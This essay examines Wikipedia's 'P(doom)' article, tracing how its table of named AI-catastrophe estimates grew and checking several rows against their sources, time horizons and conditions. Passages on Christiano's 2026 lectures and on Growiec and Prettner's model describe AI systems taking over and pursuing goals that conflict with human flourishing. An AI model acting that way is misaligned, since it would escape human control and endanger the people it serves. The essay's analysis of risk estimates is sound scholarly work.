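# Wikipedia's "P(doom)" article and its table of named estimates

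## What the article is and how its table grew

P(doom) is shorthand for the probability that a person gives to artificial intelligence (AI) causing human extinction or a comparably bad outcome. Wikipedia's article on the term centres on a table of named people and their estimates. In early December 2026 the table had 39 rows. The lowest estimate was 0%, from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, and the highest was 99.999999%, the top of the range that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gave.

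P(doom) is a subjective probability. According to the explainer *What is "p(doom)"?*, a person with a P(doom) of 20% does not mean that doom has happened in 20% of some class of past cases. The word "doom" also doesn't imply that the catastrophe is inevitable. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* describes John Graunt, a London merchant who in 1662 used parish death records to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city would die before the age of six. Anyone with the same records could repeat his calculation. There are no such records for AI catastrophes, so the table can only list what people have stated. A row is accurate if the person gave that figure, regardless of what AI turns out to do.

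Wikipedia's editors define P(doom) as the probability of "existentially catastrophic outcomes" from AI. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and the editors add that the exact outcome varies between predictions. The introduction also includes a 2023 survey in which AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would lead to extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment within 100 years. Their mean answer was 14.4% and their median 5%, so a minority of high answers pulled the mean up.

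The table has six columns: name, image, P(doom), date, notes and reference. The notes column mostly gives a short description of the person. Qualifications to the estimates are in footnotes, which 13 of the 39 rows have. For example, the computer scientist Geoffrey Irving's 50% applies only if somebody builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Nine rows have no date. The table is followed by a short passage of criticism, chiefly that the figures leave the period, the conditions and the meaning of "doom" unclear, and then by a note that an Australian rock band named its record label p(doom) Records.

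### Where the term came from

The earliest use of "P(doom)" that Wikipedia's editors cite is a comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on 25 May 2009. He was commenting on "This Failing Earth", a post on LessWrong, a forum of the rationalist community, whose members discuss how to reason well and have long been interested in the dangers of advanced AI. The editors sensibly write "presumably first used", since an older comment may turn up.

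The term spread in 2023, after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. In May of that year Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google and warned of the dangers of AI. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer, raised similar concerns in July. Journalists began to explain P(doom) to general readers that month, in *Fast Company* and at Australia's ABC News, and Kevin Roose did so in *The New York Times* in December. The table now also lists Roose's own estimate, 5–15%.

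ABC News wrote in its headline that the question "started as a dark in-joke", and for some time Wikipedia's *P(doom)* article gave the term a similar origin, as "an inside joke among AI researchers". In January 2025 Tyler objected to that phrase on the article's talk page, where editors discuss changes, but it was still in the article in August. By March 2026 the introduction instead gave the term's origin as "a shorthand for communication in the rationalist community and among AI researchers", and by December the editors had added Tyler's name and a reference to the 2009 comment.

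Tyler's comment is good evidence for the newer wording about whose term it was, because it shows a programmer using the term on a rationalist forum years before the press began using it. It is less clear whether the term began as a joke. Cosmos Institute also places its origin in rationalist circles in the late 2000s, but calls it an inside joke.

### When the article began

Wikipedia's *P(doom)* article was probably created in June 2024, judging by its references. Its creation is often dated to 2023, which is when the term spread. Wikipedia's editors usually record an access date for each source, the day one of them looked at it. In May 2025 the article's reference list had 21 entries, of which 11 had access dates of 17, 18 or 19 June 2024 and none had an earlier one. Somebody seems to have put together about half the list in those three days.

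This makes mid-June 2024 the most likely start date, though a sparser version without access dates could have existed earlier. The oldest entry in the article's revision history gives the exact day.

### Earlier and parallel lists

Other people had collected such figures before. In 2020 Michael Aird, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, announced a database of estimates of existential risk and similarly extreme outcomes. Its scope is much wider than that of Wikipedia's table, since AI is only one of the risks it covers. Aird hoped that others would expand and update it, and offered a blank spreadsheet where readers could enter their own estimates. AI Impacts, the research group behind the 2023 survey, runs a page of numerical estimates of AI risk on its own wiki, whereas almost anyone can edit Wikipedia's table.

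The collection most similar to Wikipedia's table is the *List of p(doom) values* maintained by PauseAI, a group campaigning for a halt to AI development. It is probably older than Wikipedia's table, since Yampolskiy linked to it in a post on 12 March 2024, three months before the earliest access date in Wikipedia's references. Wikipedia cites the same post as one of its two sources for Yampolskiy's range, so the two collections are not entirely independent.

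PauseAI ranks 22 named people alongside four survey averages and five other dangers, such as a gunshot wound to the chest and a year of weekly BASE jumping. A reader can see at a glance that at least one prominent person rates AI as more dangerous than one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette. The comparison is vivid, but it puts guesses about an unprecedented event beside risks that can be estimated by counting cases. PauseAI defines "doom" broadly to include an engineered pandemic that kills a large part of the population or a social collapse after a cyberattack, and it warns that definitions differ and that estimates often lack a time horizon. Its list does not include Andreessen or the software engineer Grady Booch, who are at or near 0% in Wikipedia's table. The page ends with an invitation to join the campaign.

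### From 18 rows to 39

By November 2024, Wikipedia's table had 18 rows under the heading "Sample P(doom) values". Dated copies of the article on other websites show how the table changed after that, but they don't show any name that was added and then removed between two copies.

| Date | Rows | New since the previous date | Gone since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 18 | – | – |
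| May 2025 | 21 | Emad Mostaque (Stability AI), Zvi Mowshowitz (writer on AI), Nate Silver (statistician) | None |
| June 2025 | 33 | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Andrew Critch (Center for Applied Rationality), Paul Crowley (Anthropic), David Duvenaud (formerly Anthropic), Lex Fridman (podcaster), Holden Karnofsky (Open Philanthropy), Daniel Kokotajlo (AI Futures Project), Connor Leahy (EleutherAI), Shane Legg (Google DeepMind), Eli Lifland (forecaster), Richard Sutton (computer scientist), Max Tegmark (Future of Life Institute) | None |
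| August 2025 | 33 | Benjamin Mann (Anthropic) | Altman |
| March 2026 | 31 | Altman again, Roko Mijic (known for a thought experiment about AI) | Crowley, Duvenaud, Lifland, Sutton |
| December 2026 | 39 | 15 (founder of 15.ai), Scott Aaronson (computer scientist), Destiny (live streamer), Duvenaud again, Evan Hubinger (Anthropic), Geoffrey Irving (formerly UK AI Safety Institute), David Krueger (machine-learning professor), William MacAskill (philosopher), Kevin Roose (journalist) | Mijic |

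The table in Wikipedia's *P(doom)* article had twelve more names in June 2025 than in May. The access dates of the new references run from 23 May to 9 June, and six of the twelve fall on 31 May. One or two editors could have added most of them.

The new rows also depended less on journalists asking people for their figures. In May 2025, ten of the 21 rows relied on two press articles, the one in *Fast Company* and Roose's. Nine of the twelve people added later had given their figures in videos, podcasts, forum posts or social media posts. Two of the nine had appeared on *Doom Debates*, a YouTube show whose host, Liron Shapira, debates the risk with guests.

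At about the same time, editors changed the heading to "Notable P(doom) values". This fits better than "sample", because the table lists people who happened to give a number in public and whom some editor thought worth adding.

All 21 people listed in May 2025 were still in the table in December 2026, although several of their figures had changed. Turnover was limited to people added later, and some of their entries were odd from the start. Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was first listed at ">50%", based on a 2016 CNN article that quoted an old remark about AI and the end of the world. That row was gone by August 2025, and by March 2026 Altman was back at ">0%", based on an October 2025 interview. Sutton was listed at 0%, but a footnote in the August 2025 copy explained that Sutton does not consider human extinction necessarily bad, so the zero is a value judgement and doesn't show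 how likely Sutton thinks extinction is.

Mijic's figure was −60% to −50%. A probability cannot be negative, so this was at best a way of claiming that AI makes humanity safer. The row was at the bottom of the table, which editors had by then put in alphabetical order. A copy of Wikipedia's *P(doom)* article that another site stored on 15 March 2026 has the other 30 rows but not Mijic's, so the number of rows in a given month depends on the day.

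Neither March 2026 copy has a Date column, so editors must have added it between the middle of that month and the beginning of December 2026. Before that, the table listed a figure Legg gave in a 2011 LessWrong question-and-answer post alongside figures from 2025, and readers could tell the dates only from the references. The column has not fixed this problem in every row. Over the same months, the number of explanatory footnotes grew from five to thirteen, which probably helped careful readers as much as the dates did.

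### September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. In a post on X, Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Coxon said their safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, but did not call it fake. Coxon also said that researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not be making such a decision alone.

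The number came from Evan Hubinger, a colleague who stayed at Anthropic and leads alignment science there (research on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend). Hubinger replied that Coxon was right and that people at the company "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Hubinger also conceded in the reply that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

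Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction. Some saw Hubinger's reply as a communications blunder and others as marketing, weeks before Anthropic was due to go public. Axios pointed out that the position was old, and cited estimates by Hinton, Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. All three had been in Wikipedia's table since at least November 2024.

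Axios offered a plausible reason why the number caused such alarm. People inside a laboratory can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, but people outside it hear a safety warning, and almost nobody would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of disaster.

News coverage dropped some of the figure's detail. McGreevy (2026), in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, kept the "over" and the decade, while the headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) omitted the decade. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026), from the local news site SFist, gave the figure as 10%, without the "over". It added that Hubinger considered current risks low, and summarised the 10% as the chance "without proper safeguards", a condition missing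 from the sentence that gives the number.

Outlets also disagree about the day. Stanciuc dates the reply to the day after the resignation, which would be 9 September, but Wikipedia's row gives 8 September. The row is probably right, at least in American time. In *Anthropic Researcher says More Than 10% Chance AI 'could Kill All Humans'*, lamplighter (2026), a user of the discussion site Drudge Retort, shared coverage that includes a post about Hubinger's statement time-stamped 11:06 pm on 8 September.

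Four of the nine rows that editors added between March and December 2026 are based on statements made that September and October. The software engineer known as 15 posted a figure of under 1% within two days of Hubinger's reply, and Irving and Aaronson gave theirs in October. Hubinger's row lists ">10%" and cites a CNBC report that an editor looked at on 15 October. The row's footnote specifies human extinction "within the next decade" from 2026, so it is one of the few rows that specify both an outcome and a period.

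## Checking a row against its source

Hubinger's row is easy to check, because news outlets quoted the post containing the figure and the row reproduces it. Other rows take more work, and some have had the wrong figure for months. The check has five steps:

1. Open the reference, and read any footnote attached to the figure.
2. Find the original statement: the interview, post, book or talk in which the person gave the figure.
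3. See whether that statement contains the person's own estimate.
4. Compare the estimate with the row.
5. Work out when the person made the statement.

### Opening the reference

Fifteen of the 39 rows rely on a podcast, a video or a transcript of one, and some of these run for hours. For eight of the fifteen, the reference leads to the relevant moment or passage. The reference for the live streamer Destiny leads to 0:59:37 to 0:59:52 in a *Doom Debates* transcript. According to the episode's title, Destiny raises his P(doom) at the end, so an earlier passage could give a different number. The other seven references, including Andrew Critch's and Connor Leahy's, lead only to the whole recording. Searching the transcript for "doom" or "percent" is usually the quickest way to find the estimate.

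Social media posts can disappear, and only the reference in Max Tegmark's row includes an archived copy. If a post cited in another row is gone, a reader may need to look for it in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine.

### Finding the original statement

A press article can be the original statement if the journalist asked the question and printed the answer. Often, though, the journalist is repeating a number that the person gave somewhere else.

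Eliezer Yudkowsky's ">95%" is second-hand. The row cites Fast Company's *P(doom) is AI’s latest apocalypse metric. Here’s how to calculate your score* (2023), a roundup of figures from well-known people, which reported that Yudkowsky's number was higher than 95. The row doesn't show where Yudkowsky gave the number, or what period or outcome it covers. The rows for Grady Booch, Dan Hendrycks, Jan Leike, Casey Newton and Kevin Roose depend on the same article, so a mistake in it could affect all six people's figures.

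The "c. 15%" for Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, comes from Roose's December 2023 article in *The New York Times*. To check it, a reader has to trace the figure through that article to the occasion when Khan answered the question, and see how the question was worded. Until then, the safe wording is "Roose reported in December 2023 that Khan's estimate was about 15%". Yudkowsky's estimate, which comes from *Fast Company*, needs the same treatment.

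### Looking for an estimate

Some sources give no numerical estimate, and an editor has inferred one from the wording. The clearest case is Sam Altman's first row, at ">50%". Wikipedia cited an old CNN article that quoted Altman as saying that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world". An editor evidently took "most likely" to mean more than half. But Altman gave no number, and CNN's quotation has an ellipsis just before "most likely".

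Altman's present row, ">0%", has a milder version of the same problem. Its footnote quotes the words "Big enough to take seriously". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also has ">0%", with the footnote "Worth researching really carefully". The figure is strictly correct for both, but it is less informative than the quoted words because it fits anyone who doesn't rule catastrophe out. In a column of percentages it also looks like a very low estimate, whereas a risk big enough to take seriously might be 1% or 30%.

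The "10–90%" listed for Holden Karnofsky marks the limits beyond which Karnofsky considers other people overconfident. It comes from a 2022 post on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety, about what to do if somebody develops transformative AI very soon. Karnofsky wrote of not having "much sympathy" for people who are highly confident either way about an AI takeover, meaning those who put the odds under 10% or over 90%. Karnofsky's own estimate was presumably between the two numbers, but the passage doesn't give it. The passage is also about takeover, which need not mean extinction, and it assumes that the technology arrives soon. The article's footnote helpfully quotes it. As late as March 2026, Wikipedia had instead given Karnofsky 50%, citing an article in *The Spectator*.

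The 0% that Wikipedia once listed for Richard Sutton was a value judgement about extinction. Someone who doesn't consider extinction a catastrophe could think it very likely and still answer 0%, so editors were right to remove the row.

Roko Mijic wrote in a January 2026 post, "My P(doom) is negative 50%". This can only make sense as a difference between two probabilities, with AI lowering the chance of doom by 50 percentage points compared with a future without AI. The chance of doom without AI would then have to be at least 50%. Mijic may believe this, or the post may have been a provocation. Either way, the figure is not a P(doom) in the sense used in the other rows.

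### Comparing the estimate with the row

Yoshua Bengio's row had the wrong number for at least nine months. Wikipedia gave his estimate as 20% in May 2025, but by June it was 50%. It was still 50% in March 2026, and by December it was 20% again. The table cited the same July 2023 interview throughout, so it contained no evidence that Bengio had changed his mind.

In that interview, published in ABC News' *AI’s dark in-joke* (2023), Bengio said, "I got around, like, 20 per cent probability that it turns out catastrophic." The reporters then listed some of the inputs behind the answer, including a 50% probability that AI would reach human-level capabilities within a decade and a more than 50% probability that AI, or people using it, would turn the technology against humanity at scale. Bengio also put the chance of holding off such attacks at "maybe 50 per cent".

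The footnote in the May 2025 table quoted the first two inputs but not Bengio's answer. An editor comparing the row with its footnote would have seen "20%" beside a quotation containing "50 per cent" twice, and could easily have wrongly changed the figure without opening the article. This is a guess, but it fits the sequence of events. The current footnote begins with Bengio's answer, which should make the same mistake less likely.

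A little arithmetic would also have exposed the error. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, set out a way of combining such inputs. It uses four statements, all of which assume no relevant change in regulation:

- **A:** within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI system at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- **B:** given A, someone will deliberately instruct such a system to do something catastrophic.
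- **C:** given A, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- **D:** if A happens, and then B or C, existing defences will protect us.

The risk is then approximately

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, assuming they are independent given A. ABC News' inputs correspond roughly to the three factors. The first is 0.5, the second is between 0.5 and 1, and the third is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The product is therefore between 12.5% (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) and 25% (0.5 × 1 × 0.5), so these inputs can't produce an answer of 50%. If B and C each have a probability of 50%, the middle factor is 75% and the product is 18.75%, which matches "around, like, 20 per cent".

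The match is not exact. ABC News described the first input as human-level AI, whereas statement A is about an affordable superhuman system, and the interview mentions "several inputs" without listing them all. But if Bengio did reach the 20% in roughly this way, the figure covers about ten years and assumes that governments do little, and the row states neither condition. The row also doesn't show that the outcome may be broader than extinction. Bengio's FAQ includes severe damage to human rights and democracy among the catastrophic harms of concern.

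Dario Amodei's row has the opposite fault. Its figure of 10–25% is genuine, but the cited article, Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), includes only the 25%, not the 10%. Asked on stage for a P(doom), Amodei said, "I really hate that term", and then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well".

The lower bound is from 2023. That July, Fortune (2023) quoted Amodei as saying there was a risk, "maybe 10% or 20%", that this would go wrong. By 7 October the range had become 10–25%, according to a post by Liron Shapira, the host of *Doom Debates*. CryptoRank, a news aggregator, reported the same range from an interview and described the outcome as a catastrophic event with far-reaching consequences for human civilization. The row cited Roose's article for the range until at least August 2025, and from June it also cited Shapira's post. By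 March 2026 editors had replaced both citations with one to Axios without changing the figure.

So the row now combines a range from 2023 with the date of a single number from September 2025. A better source is Amodei's June 2026 interview with Emily Chang of Bloomberg. According to the summary published with the transcript, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he reaffirmed a 10–25% chance of civilizational collapse (1:05:49 in the recording). It would be more accurate to cite Amodei as either "25% in September 2025" or, after listening to the passage, "10–25% in June 2026".

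### Dating the statement

The Date column mixes three kinds of date: when the person made the statement, when somebody published it, and when a Wikipedia editor looked at the source. Only the first shows when the person held that view.

Shane Legg's row has the worst error. The column dates the estimate of "c. 5–50%" to 23 May 2025, but that is the access date of Legg's 2011 LessWrong post. A reader would naturally take the figure as a Google DeepMind co-founder's view in 2025, when it is fourteen years older. The range also looks firmer than Legg's answer was. If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a collection of such remarks, gives Legg's wording as maybe 5% and maybe 50%, which is closer to "I don't know" than to a range with considered endpoints.

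Marc Andreessen's row has the same fault on a smaller scale. Its date, 19 June 2024, is the access date of a *New Yorker* article published on 11 March. Benjamin Mann's date is also an access date, but it is only two days late, which hardly matters. The fault is easy to spot. If the date in the column matches the "Retrieved" date in the reference, the source may have been published earlier.

The table dates Toby Ord's 10% estimate to October 2023, when ABC News published the article it cites, but Ord had already published the estimate in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, as a risk over the following hundred years. The later date makes the estimate look like a response to GPT-4 and the public alarm of 2023, though it predates both.

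Wikipedia gives two dates for the same *Fast Company* article. The reference list and the date column in Leike's row have 12 July 2023, but the rows of Booch and Hendrycks have 7 December 2023. The column is blank in the rows of Newton, Roose and Yudkowsky, which rely on the same article. December is right, going by the date on a summary of the article, and somebody probably swapped the day and the month. That places the article a day after Roose's in *The New York Times* and about five months after ABC News' interview with Bengio.

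Editors could fill in most of the nine blank dates from references already on the page. But a reference's publication date only shows the latest the person could have given the figure, so for a second-hand row, "by December 2023" is more accurate than "in December 2023".

### What kinds of sources the rows use

Sorted by main source, the 39 rows in December 2026 were as follows.

| Main source | Rows | People |
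|---|---|---|
| Press article | 17 | Amodei, Andreessen, Bengio, Booch, Christiano, Hendrycks, Hubinger, Khan, LeCun, Leike, Musk, Newton, Ord, Roose, Shear, Yampolskiy, Yudkowsky |
| Podcast, video or transcript | 15 | Aaronson, Altman, Buterin, Critch, Destiny, Duvenaud, Fridman, Hassabis, Hinton, Kokotajlo, Krueger, Leahy, MacAskill, Mann, Mowshowitz |
| Social media post | 4 | 15, Irving, Mostaque, Tegmark |
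| Forum post or newsletter | 3 | Karnofsky, Legg, Silver |

Paul Christiano and Roman Yampolskiy are in the first group, but their rows also cite posts of their own.

Two Wikipedia policies apply to this mix. The policy on living people covers every page, including tables, and requires editors to remove poorly sourced contentious claims at once, without waiting for a discussion. It also bars the use of self-published sources, such as blogs and social media posts, for claims about a living person, unless that person wrote them. The policy on original research forbids editors to draw conclusions that their sources don't state, although it allows simple arithmetic.

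Altman's ">50%" was original research, because an editor inferred the number from "most likely". Karnofsky's "10–90%" is also original research, because the post does not offer the range as Karnofsky's estimate. Shapira's post about Amodei was a self-published claim about another person, which the policy on living people rules out. Citing Axios instead fixed that problem, but Axios does not give the lower bound.

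The exception for people writing about themselves applies only if the material is not unduly self-serving, makes no claims about others, and leaves no reasonable doubt that it is authentic, and if the article as a whole does not rely mainly on such sources. The last condition could become a problem for this table, since 22 of its 39 rows have no press article as a source. Not all of those rows rely on self-published sources, however. Hassabis, for example, was speaking on *Hard Fork*, a podcast produced by *The New York Times*.

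*Doom Debates*, the main source for four rows, is harder to classify. Shapira publishes it, so an episode title such as "Top AI Professor Has 85% P(Doom)" is his claim about a guest, while the recording contains the guest's own statement. Editors can defend a row much more easily if it cites the moment of the answer than if it relies on the title. The references for Vitalik Buterin and Destiny meet that standard, but those for Critch and David Duvenaud need a time stamp.

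There is a good case for allowing people's own statements as sources, because a P(doom) is a report of what someone believes, and that person is best placed to make it. A journalist relaying the estimate can lose detail, as happened with the "over" in Hubinger's "over 10%". The software engineer known as 15 specified human extinction by 2100 in a single post, which is more detail than most of the press articles provide. A table limited to press sources would also be dated. Of the 17 rows in the first group, 15 rely on articles from 2023 or 2024, and only Amodei's and Hubinger's have newer ones.

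Editors can use press coverage to decide who belongs in the table and still take each figure from the person's own words. This would address the case against citing posts, which is mostly about selection. Anyone can post a percentage, and press coverage is some evidence that people outside a small circle care about it. Posts can also be jokes, as Mijic's row suggests. Christiano's row already cites both a newspaper and Christiano's own post, and would be a sensible model for the rest.

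## Comparing two figures and citing one

Two accurate rows can measure different things. The table gives Hubinger ">10%" and Ord "10%", but Hubinger's figure covers ten years and Ord's covers a hundred. Before comparing two rows, a reader should check that they match on the outcome (what counts as doom), the time horizon (the period the figure covers) and the condition (what the speaker assumes will happen first). The table rarely makes this easy. Only four of the 39 rows, including Christiano's, Hubinger's and Yampolskiy's, have a footnote that gives the period, and Ord's row has no footnote.

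### Outcome

The table lists Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method that made ChatGPT possible, at 50%. The best source for his view at the time is his April 2023 post "My views on 'doom'", which gives separate probabilities for separate outcomes. If Anyone Builds It quotes two of them, both for the ten years after people build AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Christiano gave a 20% probability that most humans die in that period and 46% that humanity has "somehow irreversibly messed up our future". The row's footnote rounds the 46% to about 50% and adds a figure for AI takeover, also about 20%. The footnote also describes the deaths as human extinction, which slightly overstates the post, because the death of "most humans" leaves survivors.

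Takeover and mass death partly overlap. If they never happened together, they would account for 40 of the 46 percentage points, and if they always did, for only 20. The remaining 6 to 26 points cover futures in which AI doesn't take over and most people live, but humanity has permanently damaged its prospects in some other way. The software engineer known as 15 put extinction alone at under 1%. The comparable figure is Christiano's 20%, or something lower, not the 50% in the table.

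The row is also three years out of date. Two days after Hubinger's post, Chivers reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) that Christiano now saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Christiano then gave that year's Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto from 9 to 11 November (AI Safety Foundation, *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*). Wells reported in *Driverless* (2026) that Christiano opened the first lecture by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots", and that one person could no more stop them than stop the US military. If development continues as fast as possible, he said, the chance is "something like a coin flip".

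Christiano's 2023 and 2026 figures are both about 50%, but they measure different things, so a reader could easily miss that his view had changed. The 2026 figure is for takeover within the next three years only, and in 2023 he had put takeover at about 20%. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarised the new view as a 50% chance that "things end disastrously" if we press ahead as fast as we can. That summary keeps the condition but omits both takeover and the three-year limit, which makes the new figure look even more like the old one.

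### Time horizon

There is a simple way to convert a probability from one period to another if the risk is the same every year. A probability p over t years becomes

1 − (1 − p)^(T/t)

over T years. Taking Hubinger's figure as exactly 10% over ten years, the result for a hundred years is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Ord's 10% over a hundred years works out at about 1% over ten. On this assumption, Hubinger thinks the next decade is about ten times as dangerous as an average decade in Ord's century.

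The assumption may well be wrong for AI. If most of the danger comes when somebody first builds superintelligence, survivors may face little further risk, and Hubinger's figure for the century could be barely higher than for the decade. Citing 65% as Hubinger's P(doom) would therefore be misleading. Even without the assumption, the probability of doom can't fall as the period gets longer, so Hubinger's estimate for a century must be over 10%, and Ord's for any one decade of his century can't be more than 10%.

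The ten years in Christiano's 2023 figures start when powerful AI arrives, so a reader can't place them on a calendar without also forecasting that date.

His 2026 figures do have dates, and the formula can help check them. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said the risk of takeover within a year was closer to 10% than to 1%. A steady 10% a year comes to 27% over three years, well short of a coin flip, which would need about 21% a year. The two statements are still compatible, because the coin flip assumes development at full speed, and Christiano told Patel that the one-year risk would then be significantly more than 10%. He had also said in Toronto that much of the three-year risk was "further out".

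Writers who repeat a figure often shorten or lengthen its horizon. Shendruk (2026), in the newsletter *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly but changes it to "by 2030" a few paragraphs later. At a steady rate, a 10% risk over the decade would be only about 4% by the end of 2030.

### Condition

To compare Geoffrey Irving's 50%, which assumes superintelligence, with an unconditional figure, a reader has to supply the missing probability:

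P(doom) = P(superintelligence) × P(doom if it exists) + P(no superintelligence) × P(doom without it).

Suppose the reader thinks there is a 40% chance that anyone builds superintelligence. This figure is an illustration, not Irving's. The first term, which uses Irving's estimate, is then 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. If weaker AI had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the second term would add 3 points, for a total of 23%. A reader who starts from a 90% chance of superintelligence gets 45% from the first term alone.

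People with the same overall figure can also disagree about what happens once the technology exists. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, split the question into four probabilities. The first, p₁, is that transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. The others are that it takes over (p₂), that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start (p₃), and that its goals are good at first but it can't correct them when circumstances change (p₄). Each of the last three assumes that the earlier steps have led there. Then

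P(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If all four probabilities are 50%, P(doom) is about 19%. If p₁ is 100%, p₂ and p₃ are 30% and p₄ is 50%, it is about 20%. Two people with these estimates would look alike in a table, but once transformative AI arrived, the first would have to raise their estimate to 37.5%, while the second could keep theirs unchanged. Growiec and Prettner match the first set of inputs to Bengio's figure and the second to Amodei's, and they warn readers not to attribute the inputs to either man.

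Max Tegmark's ">90%" has no footnote, so the table doesn't show whether the estimate is conditional. It probably is. An unconditional figure above 90% would mean that Tegmark saw less than a 10% chance of avoiding catastrophe by any route, including the kind of pause that the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, called for in 2023. A campaigner could be that pessimistic, but would more naturally give a figure for what happens if companies carry on as they are. Anyone who wants to rank Tegmark above Irving would first need to check the archived post for a condition.

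### Hinton's two numbers

The table gives two figures for Geoffrey Hinton: over 50% as an "independent impression" and 10–20% "all things considered". An independent impression is what a person believes before adjusting for what others think. Both figures come from a question-and-answer session in June 2024 with METR, a group that tests AI models. Hinton said he actually thought the risk was more than 50%, but didn't usually say so because other people thought it was lower. His all-things-considered figure of 10–20% took into account the opinions of everybody he knew.

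Which of Hinton's two figures to use depends on the purpose. Someone deciding how worried to be on Hinton's authority should use the lower one, since he would act on it if he trusts his colleagues' judgement. Someone collecting expert opinions to average should use the higher one. All-things-considered figures already include the views of other experts, so averaging them counts the same opinions more than once. The distinction appears in the table only for Hinton, and the other 38 figures could be of either type.

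Later works usually give only one of the two figures, without saying which it is. *If Anyone Builds It* gives only the "more than 50 percent" figure, although it introduces it as a personal estimate. The textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) gives only 10–20%.

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, give 50%, but their footnote leads to a different interview. The interviewer asked Hinton whether he was optimistic that humanity could find a good way forward, and he answered, "I'm kind of 50-50 on that." It is a stretch to read this answer about optimism as a 50% chance of extinction. An earlier footnote in the same paper cites Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance of extinction within three decades, which would have suited the list much better. Growiec and Prettner also give 50%, taken from the PauseAI list. PauseAI's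 note on Hinton mentions the same "50-50" remark, so this figure probably comes from it too.

### What happens to the figures in print

Amadori and colleagues introduce Wikipedia's list as estimates of "the risk of human extinction from losing control of ASI" (artificial superintelligence) and give figures for six people, but the description is wrong for at least two of them. Christiano's 50% includes futures with no loss of control in which most people survive. Amodei's 10–25%, as their own footnote shows, is for something going badly wrong "on the scale of human civilization", including through misuse and conflict between states. The footnote quotes Amodei on *The Logan Bartlett Show*, a podcast, which makes it a better source for his range than the Axios article in Wikipedia's row.

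The differences between works are easiest to see side by side.

| Person | Wikipedia, December 2026 | Amadori and colleagues | Growiec and Prettner | Grey and Segerie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 50% | 50% | about 50% | 46% |
| Hinton | 10–20%; >50% | 50% | 50% | 10–20% |
| LeCun | <0.01% | 0% | 0%; <0.01% | <0.01% |
| Yampolskiy | 99.9–99.999999% | – | almost 100% | 99.9% |

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has the lowest figure of the four, at "<0.01%". The footnote in his row quotes him as calling the risk "Less likely than an asteroid wiping us out". That quote includes no percentage or time period, so the figure looks like somebody else's conversion. Rounding it down to 0% also changes the claim from very unlikely to impossible.

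Growiec and Prettner use both versions and a third. To show that even LeCun's estimate would justify a lot of spending on safety, they set p₃ and p₄ at 1% each, for a total risk of about 2%. That figure assumes AI has already taken over. Their own illustration of LeCun's view also includes a 50% chance that transformative AI arrives and a 1% chance that it then takes over, which lowers the risk to 0.01%. The risk in the spending calculation is therefore about 200 times the one they list under LeCun's name.

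Their main result doesn't depend on anybody's P(doom). They ask how much risk of extinction a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would accept in exchange for faster economic growth. In their baseline, AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, the planner discounts the future at 3% a year, and the coefficient of risk aversion is 1.5. The planner would go ahead only if the chance of immediate extinction at takeover were below 0.28%. (One passage of the April 2026 version misprints this as 0.0028%.) The limit is so low because, with a coefficient above 1, welfare approaches a ceiling as consumption grows, so no amount of wealth makes up for a substantial risk of extinction.

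This planner would reject the risk whether the right figure is 5% or 95%. Of the 39 people in the table, only Andreessen, Booch and LeCun have figures clearly under the limit. But the result depends heavily on the planner's preferences. With a coefficient of exactly 1, the ceiling disappears and the acceptable risk jumps to about 45%.

Wikipedia's introduction now cites this paper as evidence that even small risks would justify substantial investment in AI safety. The paper took its estimates from a different list of P(doom) figures than the one in Wikipedia's article. The citation does little harm, because Wikipedia's editors cite the paper for its economics, but it would be a mistake to count the paper's table of estimates as independent confirmation of Wikipedia's.

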